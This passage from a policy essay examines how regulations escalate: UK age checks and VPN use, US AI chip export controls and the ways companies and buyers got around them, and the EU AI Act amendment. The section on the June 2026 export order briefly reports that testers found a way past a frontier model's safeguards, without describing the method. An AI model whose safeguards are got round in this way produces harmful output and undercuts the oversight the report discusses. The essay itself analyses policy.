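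Some visitors moved to sites that ignored the law. Of 17 such sites that Ofcom followed, ten gained traffic, and one grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000. But average traffic to these sites stayed roughly level, so they probably absorbed only part of the traffic that other sites lost. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had checks and ten blocked British visitors. The other 26 did neither, and such sites had been gaining popularity since January.

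An age check typically costs a site about 6 pence, so losing visitors hurts more than paying for checks. A site that complies therefore has good reason to want the duty to check ages extended to others. Pornhub stopped accepting new British users in February 2026, and its owner, Aylo, has argued that Apple, Google and Microsoft should check ages on people's devices instead.

By July 2026 Ofcom had investigated the providers of 88 adult sites, and 73 percent of the sites had since added checks or blocked British users. Ofcom had fined seven providers a total of about £4.4 million. It has also asked whether search engines, operating systems and app stores should do more. In May 2026 a third of the first-page Google results for general pornography searches led to sites with no protection. This pressure on other companies is the closest the British case comes to Mises's milk story. Ofcom has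 not yet proposed new duties for them, though it will report on app stores by January 2027.

### How many people use VPNs

Companies selling VPNs reported the most dramatic figures. Proton, a Swiss company, said its hourly sign-ups in Britain rose by more than 1,400 percent when the July duties began. That could mean a rise from 10 sign-ups an hour to 150, or from 1,000 to 15,000, and it does not measure how many people kept using the product.

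Ofcom's estimates are more useful, but they have changed. The Independent reported in late 2025 that daily users had risen from about 650,000 to over 1.4 million in mid-August and then fallen to around 900,000 by November, which made the surge look temporary. In 2026 Ofcom switched to another data supplier, whose figures show a rise from 1.2 million daily users before the duties to a sustained 2.2 million afterwards. Neither series separates children from adults.

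Surveys of children have produced widely different results. The government commissioned BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), which surveyed 2,299 children. The VPN Trust Initiative (2026), an industry group, paid for another survey, and Internet Matters, a non-profit, ran a third.

| Survey | Ages | Used a VPN | Used one to reach age-restricted material |
|---|---|---|---|
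| BMG Research | 11–17 | 22% in three months | 7% |
| Ofcom | 11–17 | 25% in six months | 5% |
| VPN Trust Initiative | 11–17 | 14% in twelve months | about 1% |
| Internet Matters | up to 17 | 8% in twelve months | about 1% |

Surveys that ask about a longer period should find a higher share of users, but those that asked about a whole year found the lowest shares. Differences in samples and wording must explain much of the gap. The industry's figure for VPN use is not the lowest, so its commercial interest alone cannot explain the disagreement. All four surveys rely on children being willing to admit that they broke rules.

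The extra million daily users are probably mostly adults. Cawthorne (2025) reports in *New research from Childnet shows that the 'surge' in VPN use* that 23 percent of the young people surveyed had started using VPNs in the previous three months, about the same share as had started a year earlier. Childnet, an online safety charity, concluded that children had not caused the summer's surge.

### Privacy and partial avoidance

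Opponents mainly object that a law meant to protect children makes adults hand over sensitive information. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed government ID photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about age. Critics also told Ofcom that distrust of the checks pushes people towards sites that don't follow British rules.

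Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, answer that companies must obey both the safety and privacy laws. Several pornography sites said that their age-check suppliers tell them only whether a visitor passed. This reduces the risk, but Discord's breach involved documents that people had to provide when an ordinary check went wrong. A system that asks more people for photo ID collects more of these documents.

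Ofcom also argues that age checks are useful even if some children avoid them. It tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14 and found that 8 percent visited a pornography site in a month. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks, and most visits lasted less than ten seconds. Only five children who visited pornography sites took part both before and after the July duties began, which is far too few to measure the duties' effect. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, though one boy who had used only Pornhub went on to try 25 other sites.

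The BMG survey also supports Ofcom's argument. Among children who had recently seen explicit sexual content, 40 percent had come across it while scrolling and 25 percent had been looking for it. Checks can protect a child who is not looking for pornography even if a determined teenager gets past them. But Ofcom found no fall in the proportion of children who encountered harmful content on social media, so the benefits so far are clearer on pornography sites.

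### The rejected limits on VPNs

In August 2025 the Children's Commissioner for England asked for age checks on VPNs, according to Tom's Guide's *New UK report recommends children should be blocked from using VPNs*. Her office had surveyed 1,020 people aged 16 to 21. The results reported in Newswav's *Government must stop children using VPNs to dodge age checks* concern the violent pornography many of them had seen as children. This is evidence of harm, but not of how often children use VPNs. In January 2026 the House of Lords voted to stop companies from supplying VPNs to under-18s. Both proposals were responses to a way around existing age checks, so they would have been good examples of escalation if the government had accepted them.

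The government consulted on age limits for VPNs between March and May 2026 and rejected them in July. In its response, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cited the risks to privacy and business and the danger that children would move to less trustworthy VPNs. The NSPCC, a leading children's charity, also opposed a ban. Among respondents, 38 percent gave priority to educating children about the rules and 34 percent to restricting their access to VPNs.

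The government also relied on the finding that children mostly get past age checks in simpler ways than using VPNs. Stan (2026) emphasises in *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan* that only about 7 percent of children use a VPN to reach restricted material, while nearly half of those who dodge a check enter a false date of birth. But a false date of birth works only against weak checks that the Act does not accept. The same survey found that 10 percent of all children had got past a check with settings or tools that changed their apparent location, including VPNs. As stronger checks replace date-of-birth boxes, VPNs could become more important.

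The age checks had expanded the VPN industry, which lobbied against rules for its own products, much as money market funds did under Regulation Q. The VPN Trust Initiative published its survey about a week before the government announced its decision. The government has not permanently ruled out limits. It asked Ofcom to study how platforms can detect VPNs and promised a further update within a year of the social media ban taking effect.

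### A minimum age for social media

The Lords also voted in January 2026 for a ban on social media for under-16s. The government first consulted on the idea and obtained a power to impose age limits by regulation, which the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 added to the Online Safety Act. On 15 June it said it would use the power. As of early December, the ban is not in force. Ministers have promised to put the first regulations before Parliament by the end of the year and expect the ban to start in spring 2027.

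The government cited a consultation with more than 116,000 responses, in which nine in ten parents backed a ban. Among the children who responded, 47 percent wanted under-16s to keep access to some platforms. People who answer consultations often have strong views, so the results are weaker evidence of public opinion than a representative poll. The department said the responses showed that the existing system was not working for families. It was criticizing the first rule, but mostly for leaving the original problem unsolved.

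Australia's Parliament passed a similar ban in November 2024, and since 10 December 2025 large platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Australia did not require pornography sites to check ages until March 2026. It therefore adopted the broader restriction before the rule Britain started with, so Britain's age checks were not a necessary step towards a ban. Concern about children and social media probably explains more of the demand for a ban in both countries than age checks do. The comparison is imperfect because Australia already had an online safety regulator and British ministers could copy its ban.

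The Online Safety Act made a British ban on social media for under-16s easier to carry out, because Ofcom already had enforcement powers and a list of age-check methods, and companies already sold the technology. In October 2026 Ofcom judged four methods reliable for checking that someone is at least 16 (VPNLab, *Ofcom picks four age checks for the UK's under-16 social media ban*, 2026). All four depend on photo ID, either directly or as a fallback, and about 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 have neither a passport nor a driving licence. Many of them will probably have to get some form of ID, which strengthens the privacy objection.

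The planned ban has already led to another proposed rule. Charities, families and companies worried that the ban would create a "cliff-edge" when children gain access at 16. In July the government announced that platforms would have to block 16- and 17-year-olds between midnight and 6am and switch off autoplay and personalised feeds, although these users could change the settings. Worries about sleep and time spent online also motivated the proposal.

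### Chatbots and phones

The Online Safety Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use, but some fall outside it because of how they work. The government has taken powers to make all of them deal with illegal content. In June 2026 it also said it would bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual content and stop other chatbots from offering them sexual role-play. In July it added compulsory breaks for under-18s to these plans and said it might ban children from some services that give harmful mental health advice. These further restrictions are not yet law, and the government plans to introduce the remaining regulations by July 2027.

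For chatbots, the evidence was mainly about the new technology. In the full consultation, 80 percent of respondents saw particular risks in chatbots that imitate friendship. Of respondents aged 16 to 21, 18 percent said young people saw chatbots as a source of emotional support. Ministers call the gap in the existing Act's coverage of chatbots a loophole, but Parliament designed most of the Act before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. American states have also begun to regulate chatbots used by children. The Act gave British ministers a convenient law to extend, but they would probably have faced demands for chatbot rules even without it.

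In September 2026 Lisa Nandy, the minister then responsible for online safety, promised a law requiring major technology companies to build protections for children into devices. Her main aim, according to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), was to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images. She cited grooming, blackmail and an Internet Watch Foundation estimate that children themselves had made 91 percent of the images. The plan moves regulation from websites to phones, as Aylo had wanted for age checks, but Nandy justified it by the abuse of children, not by failures in those checks. Apple and Google had already offered changes that she considered inadequate, and she said she would reconsider the need for a law if the companies introduced effective protections first.

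## US export controls: from AI chips to AI models

The United States has spent four years trying to close the ways around its limits on selling AI chips to China. These limits are the longest series of AI rules so far, and several of the later ones were explicitly meant to fix earlier ones. But since 2025 the government has also abandoned one major rule and allowed some powerful chips to be sold in China again.

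The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues most of these rules without a vote in Congress. Anyone exporting a controlled item needs a licence, and BIS normally refuses one where it applies a "presumption of denial". The first Trump administration used this power mainly against named Chinese companies such as Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In October 2022 the Biden administration applied it to advanced AI chips for any buyer in China.

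### Nvidia's chips for China

The 2022 rule set two thresholds. The first was a processing power score of 4,800. BIS calculates this score, now called total processing performance (TPP), by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second threshold was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips. Developers train large models on thousands of connected chips, so officials expected slow connections to be a serious handicap.

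A chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds. Nvidia therefore made the A800, which had the same processing power as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 GB/s, and later the H800, a similar version of its newer H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. Banks had similarly written 364-day credit lines to stay under a one-year cut-off.

*Where the Chips Fall*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies two mistakes in the 2022 rule. Officials underestimated how much a buyer could do with large numbers of weaker chips, and they relied too heavily on connection speed, which a manufacturer could understate or let customers adjust after the sale.

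In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection threshold, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. To stop manufacturers from selling the same power in smaller pieces, it added a second measure,

performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres.

A chip with a TPP of 1,600 could now need a licence if it was small enough. If its area was 250 square millimetres, its density would be 6.4, above the highest cut-off of 5.92. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

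The 2023 rule also dealt with sales through other countries. BIS extended licence requirements to 43 more countries and, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China.

Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was low enough to avoid the new limits. Because the rules no longer limited connection speed, Nvidia could give the H20 faster connections than the A800. It also gave the H20 more memory than the H100, which made it well suited to inference (running trained models). The figures below come from Nvidia's specifications.

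| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed until the 2023 rule |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No licence needed until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025; sales approved in August 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licensing since January 2026 |

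### Memory, machines and smuggling

The H20 exposed a gap in the 2023 rule, which restricted chips based on their computing performance but not their memory. A fast processor sits idle much of the time if data reach it slowly. High-bandwidth memory delivers data faster because its layers are stacked next to the processor. According to CSIS, this raises the transfer rate more than 130-fold, from 25 GB/s to 3,350 GB/s. Two South Korean companies and one American company made nearly all of this memory in 2023. Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered even the older generation that Huawei was buying from Samsung for its AI chips.

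In December 2024 BIS barred sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. It still let Nvidia sell the H20 there, which came with the memory attached, so the rule hurt Chinese chipmakers more than Chinese buyers of American chips.

The same package addressed several workarounds in chip manufacturing. Companies had been barred from shipping certain machines to China from American factories, but they could still sell them from factories abroad if no Americans took part. BIS extended its rules to foreign-made equipment, in some cases because it contained a single American chip. It also added 140 companies to its list of restricted firms, including some that had worked with Huawei while appearing independent.

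One loophole let the Chinese chipmaker SMIC buy certain equipment for an older factory, although it could not buy the same equipment for an advanced one. An automated overhead track carried silicon wafers across a bridge between the buildings, so the two worked as a single factory. BIS told exporters not to make restricted sales to any site physically connected to an advanced factory.

Smuggling was harder to curb by rewriting rules. CSIS cites investigations that found illegal bulk orders worth more than $100 million, some for entire servers. BIS gave exporters more warning signs to look for and required them to check where their products were going. But a seller is liable only for what it knows or should know, and a dishonest reseller in a third country can hide the final buyer. Chinese companies could also legally rent American chips in foreign data centres without importing anything.

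### The worldwide licensing rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to close these routes with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips freely. China, Russia and other adversaries faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries could buy through approved data centres or within a national limit on total computing power. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposed the rule, counted 120 countries with such limits, including India, Israel and Singapore.

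The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Someone with the weights can run the model without its developer's permission, so China could gain from a stolen model even if it never obtained the chips used to train it. BIS required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models if their developers kept the weights private. It set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, which California later adopted.

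Of all the rules on AI, this one most resembles Mises's chain of price controls. The government first restricted sales of a few chips to China, but ended up rationing them for most of the world because they could reach China by other routes. The rule would also have affected many buyers with no connection to China.

The AI Diffusion Rule never took effect as planned. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the new Trump administration announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the Bureau of Industry and Security calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a simpler replacement. Industry and several allies had protested against the rule. The law firm Pillsbury notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the government's auditors whether the press release counted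 as a rule.

The withdrawal left exporters unsure whether the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still applied. Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licences.

On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that the license requirement applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. BIS described the guidance as a clarification of existing rules. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the department had created the opening itself, and nobody knew how many chips had gone through it. Data centres could keep the chips they already had. As in New York after 1971, partial deregulation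 led to another intervention.

### Loosening the controls

The administration both tightened and loosened controls on sales to China itself, sometimes within months. In April 2025 it required a licence for exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, and Nvidia said this would cost it $5.5 billion. In August it approved sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service notes that this arrangement may conflict with the Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports, and with a federal statute that bars BIS from charging fees for export licences.

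China's ability to retaliate explains some of the loosening. In 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China, then withdrew the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies. In September BIS extended its restrictions to companies owned by firms on its restricted lists. It suspended that rule for a year in November, during a trade truce with China (Federal Register, 2025).

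In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licences for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 and began to consider each application on its merits. The H200's TPP is more than six times the H20's and more than three times the threshold set in 2022. Progress in chips explains part of this change, because a chip that was among the best in 2022 is now well behind Nvidia's newest products. But an H200 can do the same work whether or not a better chip exists, so BIS can now license sales that would have defeated the purpose of the original rule.

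Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the conditions for exporting chips such as the H200 to China. The exporter must show that Chinese sales will not delay American orders, and that the computing power it ships to China is less than half of what it ships to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before export. A separate 25 percent tariff applies to chips that enter the country on their way to foreign buyers, so the government takes a share of these sales too.

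BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese company's application to install H200s in Shanghai could therefore have a better chance than its subsidiary's application to install them in Malaysia.

The Chinese government was reluctant to accept H200s. Customs officials temporarily stopped clearing them, and other officials reportedly told companies to buy them only if necessary. China had been similarly suspicious of the H20. The government may have been bargaining for better chips or protecting Huawei's sales.

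### Congress pushes for stricter controls

Many members of Congress from both parties thought the administration was conceding too much. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would extend export controls to cloud services, so renting a chip from abroad could require a licence, as buying one does. At a hearing two days later, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Congress to reverse the policy on chip sales and write limits into law.

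Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had proposed the AI Overwatch Act a month earlier. It would give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS licensed exports of advanced chips to China and six other countries. Mast compared this to the way Congress reviews missile sales. Another bill, the GAIN AI Act, would make companies offer chips to American buyers before selling them to China.

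Two other bills, both introduced in 2025, target smuggling. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers who report violations. These bills will lapse if they do not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The bills provide different kinds of evidence that one rule leads to another. Those on cloud access, location and whistleblowers would fix weaknesses in the controls. Mast's bill responds to the administration's loosening of the controls and would take some of the decision away from the president. If it passed, future governments would find it harder to trade chip licences for magnets.

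### Renting chips abroad

The administration acted on cloud access in November 2026 with a rule issued under a 2018 export control law. BIS justified the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) by saying that existing restrictions must not be circumvented through data centres in third countries. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

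The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already exceed this limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that centres count together if their operators have linked them to work as a unit. This should stop an operator from splitting one large Chinese customer's computing among several connected buildings.

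A Chinese company could still get around the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of ten unconnected centres. Training one large model across them would be difficult, but the company could easily answer users' questions by running a copy of the model in each centre. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may change the threshold.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. The commerce secretary sees an unusually high risk that buyers there will divert chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that some chips from $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington, may have gone to China.

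American controls may now be prompting other countries to write their own rules. A few days before the announcement, Malaysia said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of powerful chips, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*. A former Malaysian deputy trade minister expected the American restrictions to reduce demand for computing across South East Asia.

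### The order against two models

By then the Commerce Department had also used its export powers to restrict AI models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Testers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from using either model.

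US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to immediately check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the case as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

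Officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether the order was necessary. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused the company of "recklessness" and said it had not taken the problem seriously. A source close to the company said it had never refused to fix anything. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the finding was too minor to justify recalling a model. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

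On 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, as Fortune (2026) reported. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Officials used a broad power for something lawmakers had hardly considered when they granted it, which is similar to what Ball feared from a Californian safety office. Congress passed the export control law in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. But in Ball's story, officials use AI safety as a pretext to protect teachers' jobs, whereas in June they were responding to a security concern, whether or not they exaggerated it. The restrictions also lasted only 18 days.

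### Government testing after June

On 2 June President Trump had already signed an executive order telling agencies to design a voluntary system for examining powerful models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* notes that officials had earlier considered 90 days. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, but Mondaq suggests that companies may find participation hard to refuse.

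The June dispute made refusing the government look more dangerous. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also called for a common standard for all developers, followed by binding regulation. OpenAI accepted restrictions too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes the government's preview of GPT-5.6 as mandatory.

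Most details of the voluntary framework for testing AI models are still secret. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the text, the measures or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). A month later, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework, as Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The White House had still not published the document on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

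Government testing of AI models would probably have expanded even without the export order. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had voluntary testing agreements with major developers, and the process began under Biden (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. The order made refusing riskier for developers, who have now seen the government force a model off the market within hours.

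The chip rules probably did little to cause the order. The legal power was older than the chip limits, and the immediate concern was the new models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. The chip rules had, however, given officials practice in applying export controls to AI, and the 2025 worldwide rule had included a control on model weights. The November rule formally removed that unused control, so the department now has no standing rule written for AI models, although it has shown that it can restrict one by letter.

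### Do the chip controls work?

ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* criticises the controls on AI chips in terms similar to Mises's. It says the policy has largely been a failure from the start and that the Biden administration "doubled down" every year by patching loopholes. ITIF argues that the controls deprive American companies of money for research and give Chinese buyers a reason to switch to Huawei. Analysts it cites expected Huawei's 2025 chip to match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost.

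The controls have made Huawei's products more attractive in China, but they did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency. The Chinese government adopted a national chip policy in 2014, and ITIF's own figures show a state investment fund of 139 billion yuan that year and another of 204 billion in 2019. A third fund of 344 billion followed in 2024. The controls may have contributed to the 2024 increase, though spending was already rising quickly.

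ITIF also cites DeepSeek's success with limited resources. This is weak evidence that the controls failed to restrict computing power, because DeepSeek used the H800, a chip the first rule did not ban. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. A developer might exaggerate such difficulties, but a Chinese one had little reason to make American policy look effective.

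The workarounds suggest that advanced chips are scarce in China. Buyers would have little reason to pay smugglers or rent computers in Malaysia if they could get equally good chips at home for the same price. China has also reportedly pressed the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and his figure for 2025 is weak evidence of how many Huawei can make now.

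The controls have probably reduced China's computing power, but none of this evidence shows by how much. Even so, Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are now some months behind the leading American ones. ITIF concedes that China's chipmakers are probably a few years behind, and it supports restrictions on the most advanced manufacturing machines, which it considers harder to replace than chips. Its case is therefore strongest against the broad worldwide rule and weakest against the controls on equipment.

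### Workarounds or rivalry with China?

Rivalry with China could explain a long series of restrictions even if none of them had side effects. In September 2022, a month before the first rule, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States needed as large a lead as possible in technologies such as AI. A government with that aim would probably have extended its controls as chips improved. Rivalry also explains the measures against Huawei that came before any limits on AI chips.

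It explains the details of the later rules much less well. BIS had little reason to drop its connection threshold within a year except that Nvidia had designed chips to fit beneath it. Raimondo said as much, and BIS gave circumvention as its reason for the 2026 rule on remote access. The memory controls are a more mixed case, because they extended the policy to a component officials had overlooked, but the H20 had shown why that component mattered.

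Pressure groups strengthened by the controls played a much smaller part. Nvidia, the American company with the most at stake, campaigned against the controls. Huawei gained a more protected home market but is in no position to lobby Congress for stricter rules. Even BIS, which might want more power, did not write the latest expansion. Most of the demand for stricter rules came from politicians and security officials who already wanted to restrain China.

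Comparisons with other countries do little to separate the causes. Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar controls on chipmaking equipment, but after negotiations with the United States, so their decisions do not show what a government would have done independently.

The loosening of 2025 and 2026 is more informative. Rivalry with China continued, but a new president dropped the worldwide rule and allowed sales that the previous government had blocked. American companies wanted the revenue, and China could threaten supplies of rare earth magnets. China's leverage was negative feedback from a foreign government, which could not appear in the domestic histories. Rivalry best explains why the controls exist, but workarounds caused several of the changes in their design, and the controls harmed both Nvidia and China, giving both reasons to push for their removal.

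## The EU AI Act: one amendment that both delayed and extended it

American officials could rewrite their chip rules within months, but the European Union could amend its AI Act only if the Parliament and the member states agreed. They agreed in 2026, before the largest part of the Act had begun to apply. The amendment gives companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk AI, but it also bans a new category of AI tools and expands what the EU's AI Office supervises.

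### How the Act works

The Act mostly regulates AI by how people use it. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases.

High-risk uses of AI are legal but heavily regulated. They include sorting job applications, scoring exams, helping decide who gets a loan, and keeping a product safe, as in robot-assisted surgery. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and show that a system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it. The Act imposes few or no requirements on most other AI.

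The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones, identified mainly by training compute, must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models, could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026.

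### General-purpose models join the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models. It sorted AI by intended purpose, and ChatGPT, which appeared the following year, has no single purpose and can write a poem or rank job applicants. Member states had begun to discuss general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release, but the release made it one of the main disputes in the negotiations.

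Industry resisted the change. In EGMF's *Joint industry statement on the AI Act*, makers of garden machinery and 13 other organisations worried that lawmakers would stray too far from the original proposal. The *Joint statement* (2023) from DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, came out in the last weeks of the talks and named general-purpose models and the Act's overlap with existing product laws as the two remaining sticking points. Lawmakers still added the duties for general-purpose models.

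This large expansion cannot have been escalation, because the EU did not yet have an AI law whose effects could have caused it. New technology explains it much better. In *High-Level Group for the Digital Markets Act Public Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a group of EU regulators pointed to the pace of AI since the product releases of 2022 and said that the question of regulating it had changed significantly.

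### The amendment of 2026

The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025 in the same Digital Omnibus as its changes to cookie and data rules. Lawmakers separated the AI part and passed it quickly because the main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, six days before the August deadline.

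| Part of the amendment | Direction | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Looser | Late technical standards and national authorities, business pressure |
| Lighter duties for smaller firms, machinery and staff training | Looser | Complaints about cost and overlapping laws |
| Ban on AI tools for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Stricter | Spread of the tools and public anger |
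| Wider role for the AI Office | Stricter | Probably slow and uneven national enforcement |

Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applications, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

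Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must take measures to support that understanding. Some concessions for small firms now extend to somewhat larger ones. AI that only helps users or improves performance no longer automatically counts as a safety component if its failure would not endanger anyone.

The amendment also took machinery off the list of products that face the full high-risk rules. Machinery makers had wanted less overlap between the AI Act and product law since the original negotiations. But because of this exemption, the EU now has to write AI requirements for machinery under separate legislation.

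### Why the deadlines moved

The Act states many of its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. For example, a system must be accurate and robust, and European standards bodies are supposed to work out how a company can demonstrate this. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. Without a standard, a firm that sells recruitment software has to guess which tests will satisfy the authorities, and may have to repeat the work when the standard appears.

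The standards were late, as were many of the national authorities and certification bodies. The amendment's preamble, in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026), says that these delays made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". It also says that the old definition of a safety component risked classifying too many systems as high-risk.

Lawmakers therefore cited the Act's effects when they amended it, but those effects led them to ease the rules. This was partly because the Act set fixed dates for duties that depended on other organisations finishing their work.

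Business pressure helps explain why lawmakers chose to postpone the duties. The Commission could instead have written technical specifications itself, which the Act allows when standards are missing, although that would also have taken time. ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, which large European companies supported, asked for more than an "administrative clean-up". It estimated that complying with regulation costs around €500 billion a year, but that figure is for regulation in general, so it is weak evidence of the AI Act's cost.

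American pressure is harder to trace. US Vice President JD Vance warned European governments against excessive AI regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, told the Commission to stop scrapping rules to please President Trump. She opposes deregulation, and her accusation is not evidence of what moved the Commission. The EU has also defied Washington on AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes how Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. The late standards would have been a serious problem even without American pressure.

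### The ban on sexual deepfake tools

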